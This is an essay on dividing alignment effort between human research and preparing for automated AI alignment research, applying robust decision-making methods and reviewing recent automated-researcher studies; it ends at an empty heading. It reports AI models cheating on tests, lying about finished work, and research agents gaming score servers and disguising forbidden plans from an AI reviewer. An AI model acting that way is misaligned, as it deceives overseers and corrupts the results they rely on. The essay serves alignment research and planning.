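# How to divide alignment effort between human research and preparing for automated research under deep uncertainty

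## The choice, and why forecasts do not settle it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check them. Mild misalignment is already common. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) lists deception, sycophancy (flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) and jailbreaks (prompts that lead a model past its safety training) among the failures that public tests can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites AI companies' own figures for coding tasks that have no solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples.

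A programmer can catch that kind of lie by running the code. The larger worry is future systems whose work no person can check and whose failures nobody can reverse. Researchers disagree about how serious that danger is, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, but many spend their careers trying to prevent it.

Alignment effort can go to human research or to preparation. Human research is alignment research that people do now and intend to be useful even if AI help never comes in time. For example, a team might train a small model to deceive, then test whether a probe that reads the model's internal activity can detect the deception. Preparation is work whose main value is that it lets later AI systems do more, or more trustworthy, alignment research. For example, Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, suggests building benchmarks for conceptual research, the theoretical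 and judgement-driven part of the field, so that AI developers have something to aim at. Such a benchmark does little for the safety of today's systems, but it becomes useful if a later model does better research because of it.

Human alignment research and preparation for automated research overlap. A probe that detects deception, for example, also helps people decide whether to trust an AI research assistant. Funders have to budget for such a project under whichever purpose matters more.

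Several kinds of decision-makers face this choice, and they have different resources to allocate. A safety team inside an AI company assigns researchers and computing time, and it can often work with models that nobody outside the company has seen. A philanthropic funder might choose between a grant to an interpretability group and a grant to a benchmark project, but has limited say over the grantee's work after that. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, where Bowkis and colleagues work, has public money and its own researchers. An individual researcher has a few years of working time and must decide which skills to build.

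### AI that does alignment research

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known case for preparation in March 2022 on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Leike proposed a minimal viable product (MVP) for alignment, using the software industry's term for the smallest version of a product that does its job. This MVP would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. Leike reasoned that people might never solve the whole problem unaided but might manage this smaller task. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. A field short of talented people could then use money and computing power to get more research done.

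OpenAI took up the idea in July 2023 with a "Superalignment" team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023) describes the team's four-year plan to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and have it solve the rest of the problem.

In April 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, defined an alignment MVP more strictly, as AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. On one route humans do all the work, and on the other they build an alignment MVP and continue with its help. Building the MVP is no harder than building the aligned superintelligence, so if people can succeed on the humans-only route, they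 can also succeed on the MVP route. The MVP route might work even if the humans-only route doesn't, because people might be able to build the MVP but nothing beyond it on their own.

That argument ranks the routes by whether people could complete them at all, not by how long each would take. Carlsmith's second argument is that once AI systems greatly speed up the development of more capable AI, safety work that still depends on slow and scarce humans will probably fall behind, unless the problem turns out to be easy or developers hold back. Carlsmith also considers alternatives, including long timelines, a sustained global pause and the emulation of human brains on computers, and thinks it unwise to rely on any of them.

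Such views are now widespread. Bowkis and colleagues call automation "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence, and describe a common version. Developers build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The agents help produce evidence that the next generation is safe, and that generation does the same for its successor. Humans hand over primary responsibility for the research once agents outperform them at every relevant task. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, frmsaul (2026) goes further and describes using AI to advance safety research as the AI companies' main alignment strategy. In early work of this kind, Chen and colleagues had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten measurable alignment failures. The best methods significantly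 reduced the failures they targeted while largely preserving the models' general ability.

### Which comes first

The value of preparing for automated research depends on whether trustworthy AI help with alignment research arrives before the danger date, the point at which a misaligned system could do irreversible harm.

If the help arrives several years before the danger date, preparation done today affects an enormous amount of later research, and AI systems could redo much of today's human research in weeks. If the danger date comes first, the benchmarks and training data go largely unused, and the only protection is what people have worked out for themselves. If the help arrives only a few months ahead, both kinds of work matter a lot, because the AI researchers would have little time and would have to start from whatever humans understood by then.

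Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research at expert level, so somebody would probably have had systems with the necessary ability for some period before a disaster. Their research might still not be trustworthy, since a scheming system could sabotage the work or withhold its best ideas, and human reviewers could miss honest mistakes. The two dates are also not independent. Leike conceded in 2022 that a system close to an alignment MVP might accelerate AI progress in general more than alignment. If so, efforts to bring the help forward could bring the danger forward too.

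One way to divide the effort is to forecast the order of events and plan around it. Africa (2026) does something close to this in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* In March 2026, Africa predicted that AI would rapidly take over the technical execution of alignment research. Africa expected humans to keep supplying the judgement needed to turn vague concerns into precise questions, and thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. Africa concluded that the field should stop funding implementation capacity, and that senior researchers with good judgement were becoming much more valuable.

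The advice is sensible if the forecast holds. If AI agents turn out to make errors in execution that only experienced engineers notice, a funder who followed the advice will have let those engineers go. If AI acquires good research judgement within a year, the funder will have built a programme around a human advantage that no longer exists. The forecast may well be good, but the allocation makes no provision for error, and a funder who hears a different forecast from an equally well-informed adviser has no obvious way to choose between them.

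### Risk and deep uncertainty

In the 1920s the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot. An insurer with decades of records on house fires faces risk, because it and its competitors can agree on roughly how many houses will burn, even though nobody knows which ones.

*Adapt or Perish*, by the policy analyst Walker (2015), divides the range between certainty and total ignorance into four levels. At the first, a planner tests how much small changes in the assumptions matter. At the second, statistics can describe the uncertainty, as in the insurer's case. At the third, planners can list the plausible futures but cannot attach probabilities to them. At the fourth, they know only that they do not know.

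Planners use the term deep uncertainty for a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects actions to results, the probabilities, or the value of the possible outcomes. The division of alignment effort seems to qualify on every count:

- Researchers disagree about the model. Some think that humans can recognise good alignment research much more easily than they can produce it, which would make AI help comparatively easy to use, and others think that persuasive but mistaken work would get through.
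- They disagree about the probabilities. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for advanced AI, observes that reasonable experts differ over when transformative AI will arrive, what form it will take and what risks it will bring.
- They can also disagree about values, for instance over how much extra speed in general AI development is an acceptable price for faster alignment research.

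A careful person can still state a probability and usefully work out what follows from it. But relying on one figure is a problem when the recommended split changes completely between figures that informed people hold. Suppose one adviser puts the chance that trustworthy help comes first at 80% and another puts it at 20%. A funder who averages them gets 50%, which neither adviser believes, and learns nothing about why they differ or what evidence would bring them together.

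### Planning without agreed odds

The planning methods for such situations grew partly out of an argument about war games. In the early 1980s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, were building detailed computer simulations of combat. When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the coming battle before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight, not prediction. RAND researchers later found a better use for imperfect models. They ran them many times under widely different assumptions to look for the conditions in which a proposed plan fails. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents this method, called robust decision making, as a way to choose when the future is hard to predict. In climate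 planning, for example, *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) points out that scientists can project the average global temperature far more accurately than extreme rainfall in one river basin. Flood planners need the rainfall projection. Walker also warns that a plan tuned to the most likely future can perform badly if events depart from it even slightly.

Planners therefore began to look for robust plans, which perform acceptably across many plausible futures even if they are best in none. When planners are unsure even which futures are possible, Walker recommends plans that can also adapt. Planners commit to some actions now, monitor chosen indicators, and prepare changes to make if those indicators reach critical levels. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used robust decision making to find ways to make the Colorado River Basin less vulnerable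 to water shortages. Flood managers in New Zealand and the national government of the Netherlands have used adaptive pathways, which set out sequences of actions and the conditions for moving between them. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* counts these as successes. However, researchers from RAND and the Dutch institute Deltares, which helped develop the methods, co-wrote the paper, and most of the plans are too recent to show whether they will protect people better than plans based on a good forecast would have. They do show that public bodies can agree on a plan without first agreeing on how likely each future is.

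Adaptive plans are riskier for AI than for flood control, where planners get new measurements every year and survive most mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks such safe feedback, because an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. A plan that waits for a warning is therefore useful only if the warning comes early enough to act on.

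People have nonetheless proposed these methods for AI several times. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged people concerned with the long-term future to rely less on expected-value calculations and more on preparing and adapting. A later series of forum posts sketched how analysts could simulate governments, companies and AI users as interacting agents and search for policies that still work across thousands of simulated futures. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators gain the capacity to act early and adjust quickly as conditions change.

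Two proposals are more specific. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that organisations that cannot agree on probabilities can still disclose what they would do in a given situation. It proposes that a public authority keep a registry where AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file these if-then plans. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (Drescher, 2026) proposes software that generates tens of thousands of scenarios to help think tanks find where their policies fail. Drescher was not aware of anyone doing this for AI governance.

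These proposals concern public policy and how organisations act in a crisis. No published work appears to apply the methods to dividing effort between human research and preparation for automated research. The planning methods below come from the published literature, but their application to this choice is new, and every figure in the running example is illustrative.

A decision-maker first lists the work that competes for effort and how long each item takes to produce results. They then assess how much alignment research AI can already do, whether its help would arrive before dangerous systems, and whether people could trust what it produced. Next, they calculate the split of effort that a stated set of probabilities implies, then test several splits against many possible futures without using those probabilities. The splits that do better become the starting point for a plan over time,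 with signposts to watch and triggers for changing course. Finally, they arrange in advance how people, money and computing power will move when a trigger is met.

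## Listing the work to be divided and its lead times

Spending half of a funder's effort on preparation can mean different things, depending on whether effort is measured in money, people or computing power. The running example is an imaginary foundation with $20 million to spend over two years. All its figures are illustrative. It can spend $12 million on 40 researcher-years at $300,000 each, $6 million on computing power, and $2 million on everything else, such as reviewers' fees. Suppose human research gets 30 of the researcher-years and $1 million of the compute, and preparation gets the rest of the budget. Each side then costs $10 million, but human research has 75% of the researcher-years and about 17% of the compute.

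The foundation therefore needs a list of work that shows people, money and compute separately for each item, along with the item's lead time. Lead time is the time from deciding on an action to when it takes effect, and it usually runs well past the end of the research. Alignment researchers have informally guessed that developers would need about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best alignment idea available at the time. If that is roughly right, a two-year project that starts now would begin to protect deployed systems around the middle of 2030.

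### Three types of alignment work

Cotton-Barratt sorts the work that AI might take over into three types:

- Empirical research is the design and running of experiments, once researchers have some idea of what they are aiming for.
- Conceptual research is work on what alignment should mean, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
- Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

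People can do all three types of work now, and a funder can prepare AI systems to do any of them, so each can appear on both sides of the foundation's budget. Researchers usually design benchmarks and other measures alongside their experiments, and often find this the hardest part. Cotton-Barratt nevertheless counts designing them as conceptual work, because AI could easily automate the rest of empirical research.

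On this view, philanthropic money would do little to speed up the automation of empirical research. AI companies have their own reasons to build agents that can plan and run experiments to make models more capable, and those agents can do much the same for alignment. But the value of the experiments depends on how good their measures are. If agents run a thousand experiments against a poor test of honesty, they may well find training methods that raise the score without making the model more honest. The prospect of running many more experiments is therefore a reason to put more effort into deciding what to measure.

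Cotton-Barratt also warns that developers might become better at training aligned systems than at measuring whether systems are aligned. Optimising for the best available measure could then give worse results than following developers' best guess about how to train.

Conceptual research is harder to automate because it offers no reliable signal of progress. A funder could help by curating training data or by building benchmarks or scaffolds (software that organises a model's work on a long task). Cotton-Barratt suggests taking a language model trained only on old texts and working out how to get it to rederive more modern theory. Cotton-Barratt concedes that better automated theorising could also contribute to dangerous technologies, but thinks the work is probably good on balance.

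Cotton-Barratt thinks that if people could automate conceptual alignment research really well, they would be more or less finished, because the resulting system could work out how to automate the rest and how far to trust it. The main purpose of automating empirical and direct work is to keep AI systems safe until then.

At the end of the article, published by the research organisation Forethought, Cotton-Barratt says the priorities depend on when the risk of losing control comes and how close automated conceptual research is. If much of the risk comes early, keeping near-term systems safe deserves more effort. If automated conceptual research is still far out of reach, curated data and scaffolds may achieve little, and AI will become able to do such research only through large programmes of automated experiments. Benchmarks for conceptual research would then keep more of their value, because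 those programmes could use them as targets. Cotton-Barratt guesses that most of the risk comes late and that conceptual automation is within reach, but is uncertain enough to recommend putting some effort into every path.

### What preparation consists of

Automation could also fail for mundane reasons. Carlsmith lists scarce data, tedious work left undone, too little time, and shortages of compute, money and staff. So a funder could supply the missing resources in advance, as well as the evaluation methods that Cotton-Barratt favours.

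A problem statement describes an open question well enough for an AI agent to start on it without help from the people who posed it. It defines the terms, records what people have tried and why it failed, and explains how to recognise a solution. Writing one takes weeks, not years, but only someone who knows the problem well can do it.

Research data is a record of how people do alignment research. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, a forum post from early 2023, points out that finished papers reveal little of the thinking behind them. It suggests that researchers keep document histories, meeting recordings, screen recordings and spoken commentary. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, estimated that narrating work would make it take 10 to 20% longer. The running example's foundation supports 20 researchers at a time. If each narrated a tenth of their work, this would take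 up to 0.4 extra researcher-years a year, at a cost of up to $120,000.

Recording researchers' work is cheap, though the benefit is uncertain. The post accepts that models trained mainly by reward would need much less of this data, and Forethought attributes much of the recent speed-up in AI progress to such training. Some researchers would also find the recording intrusive, and a leak could expose private conversations or sensitive results. But nobody can record work after it is over. *Idea: build alignment dataset for very capable models*, an older post, similarly warns that a dataset of examples of how a highly capable system should behave could take a long time to write, and that waiting until the need is obvious would probably be too late.

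Review capacity means people and institutions able to check research. The new Alignment Journal gives some idea of the lead time. Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues described its planned policies in *An Alignment Journal* on 7 April, after an earlier announcement. It opened for submissions more than six months later, on 22 October (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). The journal pays reviewers and adds a bonus for early reports, but in the first weeks four papers on its website needed nine reviewers in total and had three.

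King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts by every measure they could construct. This weakens the case for paying for more routine human review. It weakens the case for training people to check AI-produced alignment research less, because an AI reviewer of that research could itself be misaligned.

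Compute access can mean cash set aside, a contract for computing time, or an agreement that lets outside researchers use a developer's best models. In another Forethought article, James Tillman argues that some recent models keep improving on a task when given far more compute than they used on any training task. If so, spending more on compute can buy better research than money could buy before, at least where a system can detect its own progress.

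The table lists these forms of preparation alongside the human work that competes with them. Its entries are illustrative judgements for the foundation, except the six months for review capacity, which comes from the journal.

| Work | Lead time | Reversibility | Pays off with AI help, without it, or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research by people | 6–12 months | High: researchers can change projects | Mainly without, since AI could repeat much of it |
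| Long-horizon theory by people | Many years to finish; about a year for a usable partial account | Low: small specialist groups are slow to rebuild | Both, if the unfinished work is clear enough to pass on |
| Direct alignment work by people | 3–12 months, depending on the developer's training schedule | High, but nobody can go back and supervise a finished training run | Both: it makes today's systems safer, including those that do research |
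| Evaluation methods | 6–18 months | Medium: developers can train models to pass a published test | Both |
| Problem statements | 1–3 months each | High while the people who understand the problem stay in the field | Mainly with |
| Research data | Weeks to start; 1–2 years for a useful amount | Easy to stop, but unrecorded work is lost | With |
| Review capacity | At least 6 months for a journal; 1–2 years to train reviewers | Low: reviewers who leave are hard to replace | Both |
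| Compute access | 1–12 months | High for unspent cash, low for a signed contract | Mainly with |

An item's size is a weak guide to how soon it has to start. Compute is the foundation's largest preparation cost, but the foundation can wait a while before spending most of that money. Research data costs very little but loses value with every month of delay. If companies stop selling their best models, though, cash will be a poor substitute for an access agreement.

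The last column leaves out how likely AI help is to arrive in time, so people who disagree about the odds can still agree on the list. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) similarly separates the probability of a scenario from the impact a strategy would have in it.

### Choosing problems to hand to AI

Some lines of research would gain far more from AI labour than others. Alignment researchers have suggested several tests for telling which.

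The most important factor is how easily the results could mislead people. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, had this problem a few years ago. Many newcomers joined the field, and their methods could explain perhaps 40 to 60% of some piece of model behaviour. That looked like rapid progress, but what matters for safety may lie in the last few per cent. This happened without anyone cheating, because the field lacked a good measure of what mattered, and it changed course only after other researchers pushed back. AI agents could repeat the mistake on a much larger scale.

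Parallelism matters because developers can run thousands of copies of an agent. The copies help most when separate projects can proceed at the same time, as in testing safeguards on different models, and less when all the work depends on one unsolved question, as in much of the theory of intelligence.

A related test is whether the work breaks into short sub-problems, because agents can manage tasks that take a few hours before they can manage tasks that take several weeks. Work can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, a team could build a hundred training environments in parallel, even if each takes weeks.

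Funders should also ask how directly the research bears on superintelligence. Some agendas involve solving a harder problem than necessary. For example, making a model resist every hostile input might eventually prevent scheming, but it could take much longer than finding and protecting the parts of the model that hold its objectives.

The last test is whether the people who run AI companies can see the point of the work. Those companies will probably direct most of the first AI systems that can do research well, so a theory that only a few specialists understand may get no AI labour even if it is correct.

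Suppose the foundation is comparing the deception probe from the earlier example with an attempt to define deception. Work on the probe divides into many short experiments, and developers can easily see its use. The probe does well on every test except the one for the risk of misleading results, because that risk depends on having the right definition. The definition is hard to split up or check. The foundation should therefore put its human researchers on the definition now and expect AI to take over much of the work on the probe. When important work fails the tests, that can be a reason for people to do it themselves or to break it into pieces that AI could handle.

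### Theory that people may not finish

Long-horizon theory fails most of these tests, and people disagree about whether to keep funding it. The usual example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals, beliefs and choices. Its supporters hope it will eventually explain how to make a very capable system safe, but few expect practical methods within a few years. If AI soon does research much faster than people, it may overtake what theorists achieve before then.

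Shorter forecasts have already moved effort away from this work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long associated with agent foundations, branched out into other approaches partly because its staff saw a growing chance that there would not be time to finish the theory, though they still thought progress on it was crucial.

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that theoretical research can be useful even if theorists don't finish it. People will have to tell the first AIs capable of doing research what to work on, and can direct them only towards lines of research that somebody has already made reasonably clear. A partly developed theory gives the AIs something definite to continue. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what matters, when they have least reason to trust it. The argument does not depend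 on AI progress being slow.

In a comment on the post, Charbel-Raphaël agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful. It also takes time away from monitoring current systems and from policy. If the theory is misguided, passing it on could entrench a bad idea. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have invested in long-horizon theory would welcome an argument that it still matters.

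Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to assign AI agents to the theory, and that inside a company this means persuading its leaders. Jurkovic concluded that theorists should work on their credibility and put off engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap. John Wentworth replied that theorists would not need the leaders' permission, because several companies compete and at least one will probably sell access to a model close to the best, which outsiders can use for whatever they like. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies control the compute and will turn much more of it to their own research once AI can do that research. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their strongest models, and that when progress is fast, even a 90-day delay could leave outsiders with far weaker ones. Companies already have models that outsiders have not seen, so a funder of theory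 should not count on buying access later.

Nesov's argument shows that theory keeps some value if AI help comes soon, but not that theory is worth more than the alternatives. Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten is a guess with no calculation behind it. A funder can still act on what they agree on. If unfinished theory is valuable because an AI could continue it, a clear record matters as much as the results. The foundation could ask each theory group for an updated problem statement every six months, including the approaches that failed.

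Some researchers are betting on both theory and automation. Geoffrey Irving told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. He nevertheless co-founded Resolution, which pursues neglected approaches to aligning superintelligence and hopes that automated research will advance them fast enough.

### Judgement as the bottleneck

Africa's forecast that AI would take over execution before judgement is based on what makes a research task easy to automate. Africa expects AI to automate a task quickly if people can easily check the output, specify the task well and get fast feedback, if training data is plentiful, and if the task draws on few fields. Running a standard evaluation on a new model meets all of these conditions. Designing a new evaluation for flattery meets fewer. Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test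 for it meets hardly any, and the same is true of deciding what the whole field should work on.

Africa expected AI to do nearly all well-specified execution within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. Africa thought AI might double a researcher's speed at framing precise questions by acting as a sparring partner, but expected no larger change before September 2027. In three of the five research agendas Africa considered, the researchers said outright that they had not yet found the right questions. Africa therefore wanted grant-makers to fund open-ended technical work and the framing of questions instead of execution.

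Most of the evidence comes from conversations with researchers, and Africa calls the measurements of AI's ability to frame questions thin. Africa also says the conclusion would no longer hold if new ways to check claims about alignment made framing questions much easier to automate, or if good taste in research turned out to be a kind of search that AI can do well.

In a later experiment that appears to suggest the opposite, Chen and colleagues gave their AI researchers human ideas to start from, and the results did not improve, according to Anthropic. But every failure in that experiment already had a public benchmark, so people had decided what to measure before the AI began. The result suggests that human judgement adds little after that decision. The experiment did not test how well AI would choose the measures, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research contains many tasks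 with no clear standard of success.

Africa's argument gives the foundation a reason to divide its researcher-years further. Suppose 25 of the 40 go to execution and 15 to choosing and framing questions. If Africa is right, AI could soon do most of the execution, and the other 15 would become more valuable because each person who frames good questions could direct many more experiments. Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar conclusion from the need for better measures. A funder could accept this conclusion for either reason without deciding when AI help will arrive.

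### Work that serves both purposes

Like the deception probe, several other items in the table are useful with or without AI help. For example, trained reviewers can check human papers now and AI-produced papers later. Such work is attractive to a funder who doesn't know whether AI help will arrive.

For the same reason, applicants have an incentive to describe their existing work in these terms. The claim is easy to make, since almost any research produces text that a later model could learn from, and Nesov's argument extends to any research that changes the mix of directions an AI could take up. The foundation can guard against this by having someone other than the applicant score each project twice, once assuming AI help comes in time and once assuming it never does.

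The foundation can compare a project's scores with what the same money would achieve if split between pure human research and pure preparation. Suppose $1 million spent on the best pure human research is worth 8 points if AI help never comes and nothing if it does, and the best pure preparation is the reverse. If value rises in proportion to money, the foundation can split $1 million evenly between them and get 4 points in either future. A deception test that scores 6 without AI help and 5 with it is better than the split in both futures. An interpretability project that scores 7 without AI help and 1 with it may be well worth funding, but as human research, because it does worse than the split if AI help comes.

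The foundation can also ask what the applicant would do differently because of the second purpose. For example, the group building the deception probe might agree to publish known cases of deception that others can use to test an AI research assistant. If the plan would be the same without the claim to help later AI, the project should compete for the human research budget.

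## Measuring how much alignment research AI can already do

The table of work was based on the assumption that AI could repeat much of people's empirical research. Since April 2026, several groups have tested how far that is true. In some tests, people chose the problem and the measure of success, and AI agents searched for a method that scored well. In others, people gave the agents only a research question, and the agents had to work out what would count as an answer. The agents did much better in the tests where they had a score to aim at.

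### A problem with one score

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. The weak model (the teacher) labels a set of examples, some of them incorrectly, and the strong model (the student) trains on those labels. The aim is for the student to do better than its teacher, and ideally as well as if every label had been correct.

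Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set this problem for AI agents in April 2026. The models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, and each training method earned a score called the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A method that gets the student to 70% has recovered half the gap, for a score of 0.5.

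Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. They proposed ideas, trained models, read each other's findings on a shared forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. After 800 agent-hours they reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including computing time.

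The agents had some advantages besides speed. They could invent methods, while the people only tuned existing ones, and they could request a score as often as they liked. Some agents abused this by training many copies of a model and keeping the one that happened to score best. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. They disqualified the ones they found, but a method's results on new data are better evidence than its original score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

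Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The method uses the strong model's untrained predictions to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong. It raised Sonnet 4's evaluation score by half a point, which was within the noise, because the untrained predictions were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they elicited these predictions poorly, since they asked for a one-letter answer and gave the model no chance to reason first. They tried only one method, so others might have worked. Still, no one could have predicted from the scores on small models that this one would not help.

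The agents needed some human direction, but not much. They progressed much faster when each began from a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on the same few ideas. Detailed instructions made the results worse, whether they were a fixed workflow or a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Anthropic cautions that the problem was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective measure of success.

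### Ten failures with public tests

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August, tested AI agents on ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, using several measures for each. Five agents at a time worked on one failure. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read a survey of earlier research that other agents had compiled. It then proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, posted its scores on a forum and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. Researchers call this hill-climbing, because the agents keep building on whatever raises the score.

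Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these figures, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by making a model resist only one type of jailbreak. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

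According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, they also improved results on another benchmark, which the agents had not seen. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke it over several conversational turns. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This supports Cotton-Barratt's view that the value of automated experiments depends on how well people choose the measures.

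#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and could each spend up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it.

The agents constantly saw how their ideas performed and revised them, which the researchers could not do. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

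Anthropic's figures for deception should be read with similar care. The agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' methods closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one researcher came much closer to the agents than the averages suggest.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. If all five agents ran for the full 6.4 hours, they cost about $128, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $128 excludes the agents' computing time and the work of choosing and checking the benchmarks. A funder planning a budget should start from a figure closer to the $22 an hour in the weak-to-strong study, which includes computing time.

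In 30 runs that each began from a researcher's idea, agents did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same survey of published research, so both were using human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. When the researchers removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That comparison rests on single runs, but it suggests that agents benefit from published research. The experiment gives a funder a reason to stop paying people to suggest methods for well-measured failures, but it doesn't show that AI would do as well in areas where people have published little.

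#### Cheating, and a test on a larger model

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check the agents' records for cheating, and excluded 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that approved methods. None of the 39 runs produced a method that the researchers reported. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that Opus 4.8 caught, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

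They also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agents tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

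This result is more encouraging for real use than the Sonnet 4 trial. However, the score covers only the ten failures the agents were working to reduce, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some dangerous failures are rare or have not appeared yet, so there is no benchmark for agents to optimize against. Other failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test of a fix would take far longer than 30 minutes.

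### Designing experiments and interpreting results

The Anthropic agents both chose what to try and wrote the code, so their scores do not separately measure how well they designed experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two skills. In its eight AI research tasks, the model under test could only describe experiments and draw conclusions from the results, while the same second AI did all the coding in every run. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each task served as the standard.

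The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat that standard. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that it needed 2.3 times less computing time to reach a given score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. The best models' efficiency in computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

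Most of the tasks were ordinary AI development, though at least one involved making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and clear scores, and did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. Within those limits, the result is some evidence that agents can do more than carry out experiments designed by people.

Agents did less well in interpretability. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into about 131,000 features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each of 20 concepts, the agent had to find the single feature that represented it best. For Portuguese text, for example, the right feature should respond to Portuguese but not to an English article about the language. Turning the feature up should also make the model write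 in Portuguese.

The best agent scored 65.82 overall, compared with 85.56 for features that human experts had curated. The best agent came close to the expert-curated features at telling the concept apart from similar text (92.91 against 98.92), but was much worse at changing the model's behaviour (31.47 against 57.75). Tan and colleagues found that agents often designed sensible comparisons and then misread the measurements.

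The second score matters more because alignment researchers usually want to know what causes a behaviour. Removing a feature that merely accompanies deception would not stop the deception. The tests ended before the current strongest models appeared. Some of the experts' features also came from an existing public collection, so the results don't compare people and AI working under the same time limit.

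### Research questions without a score

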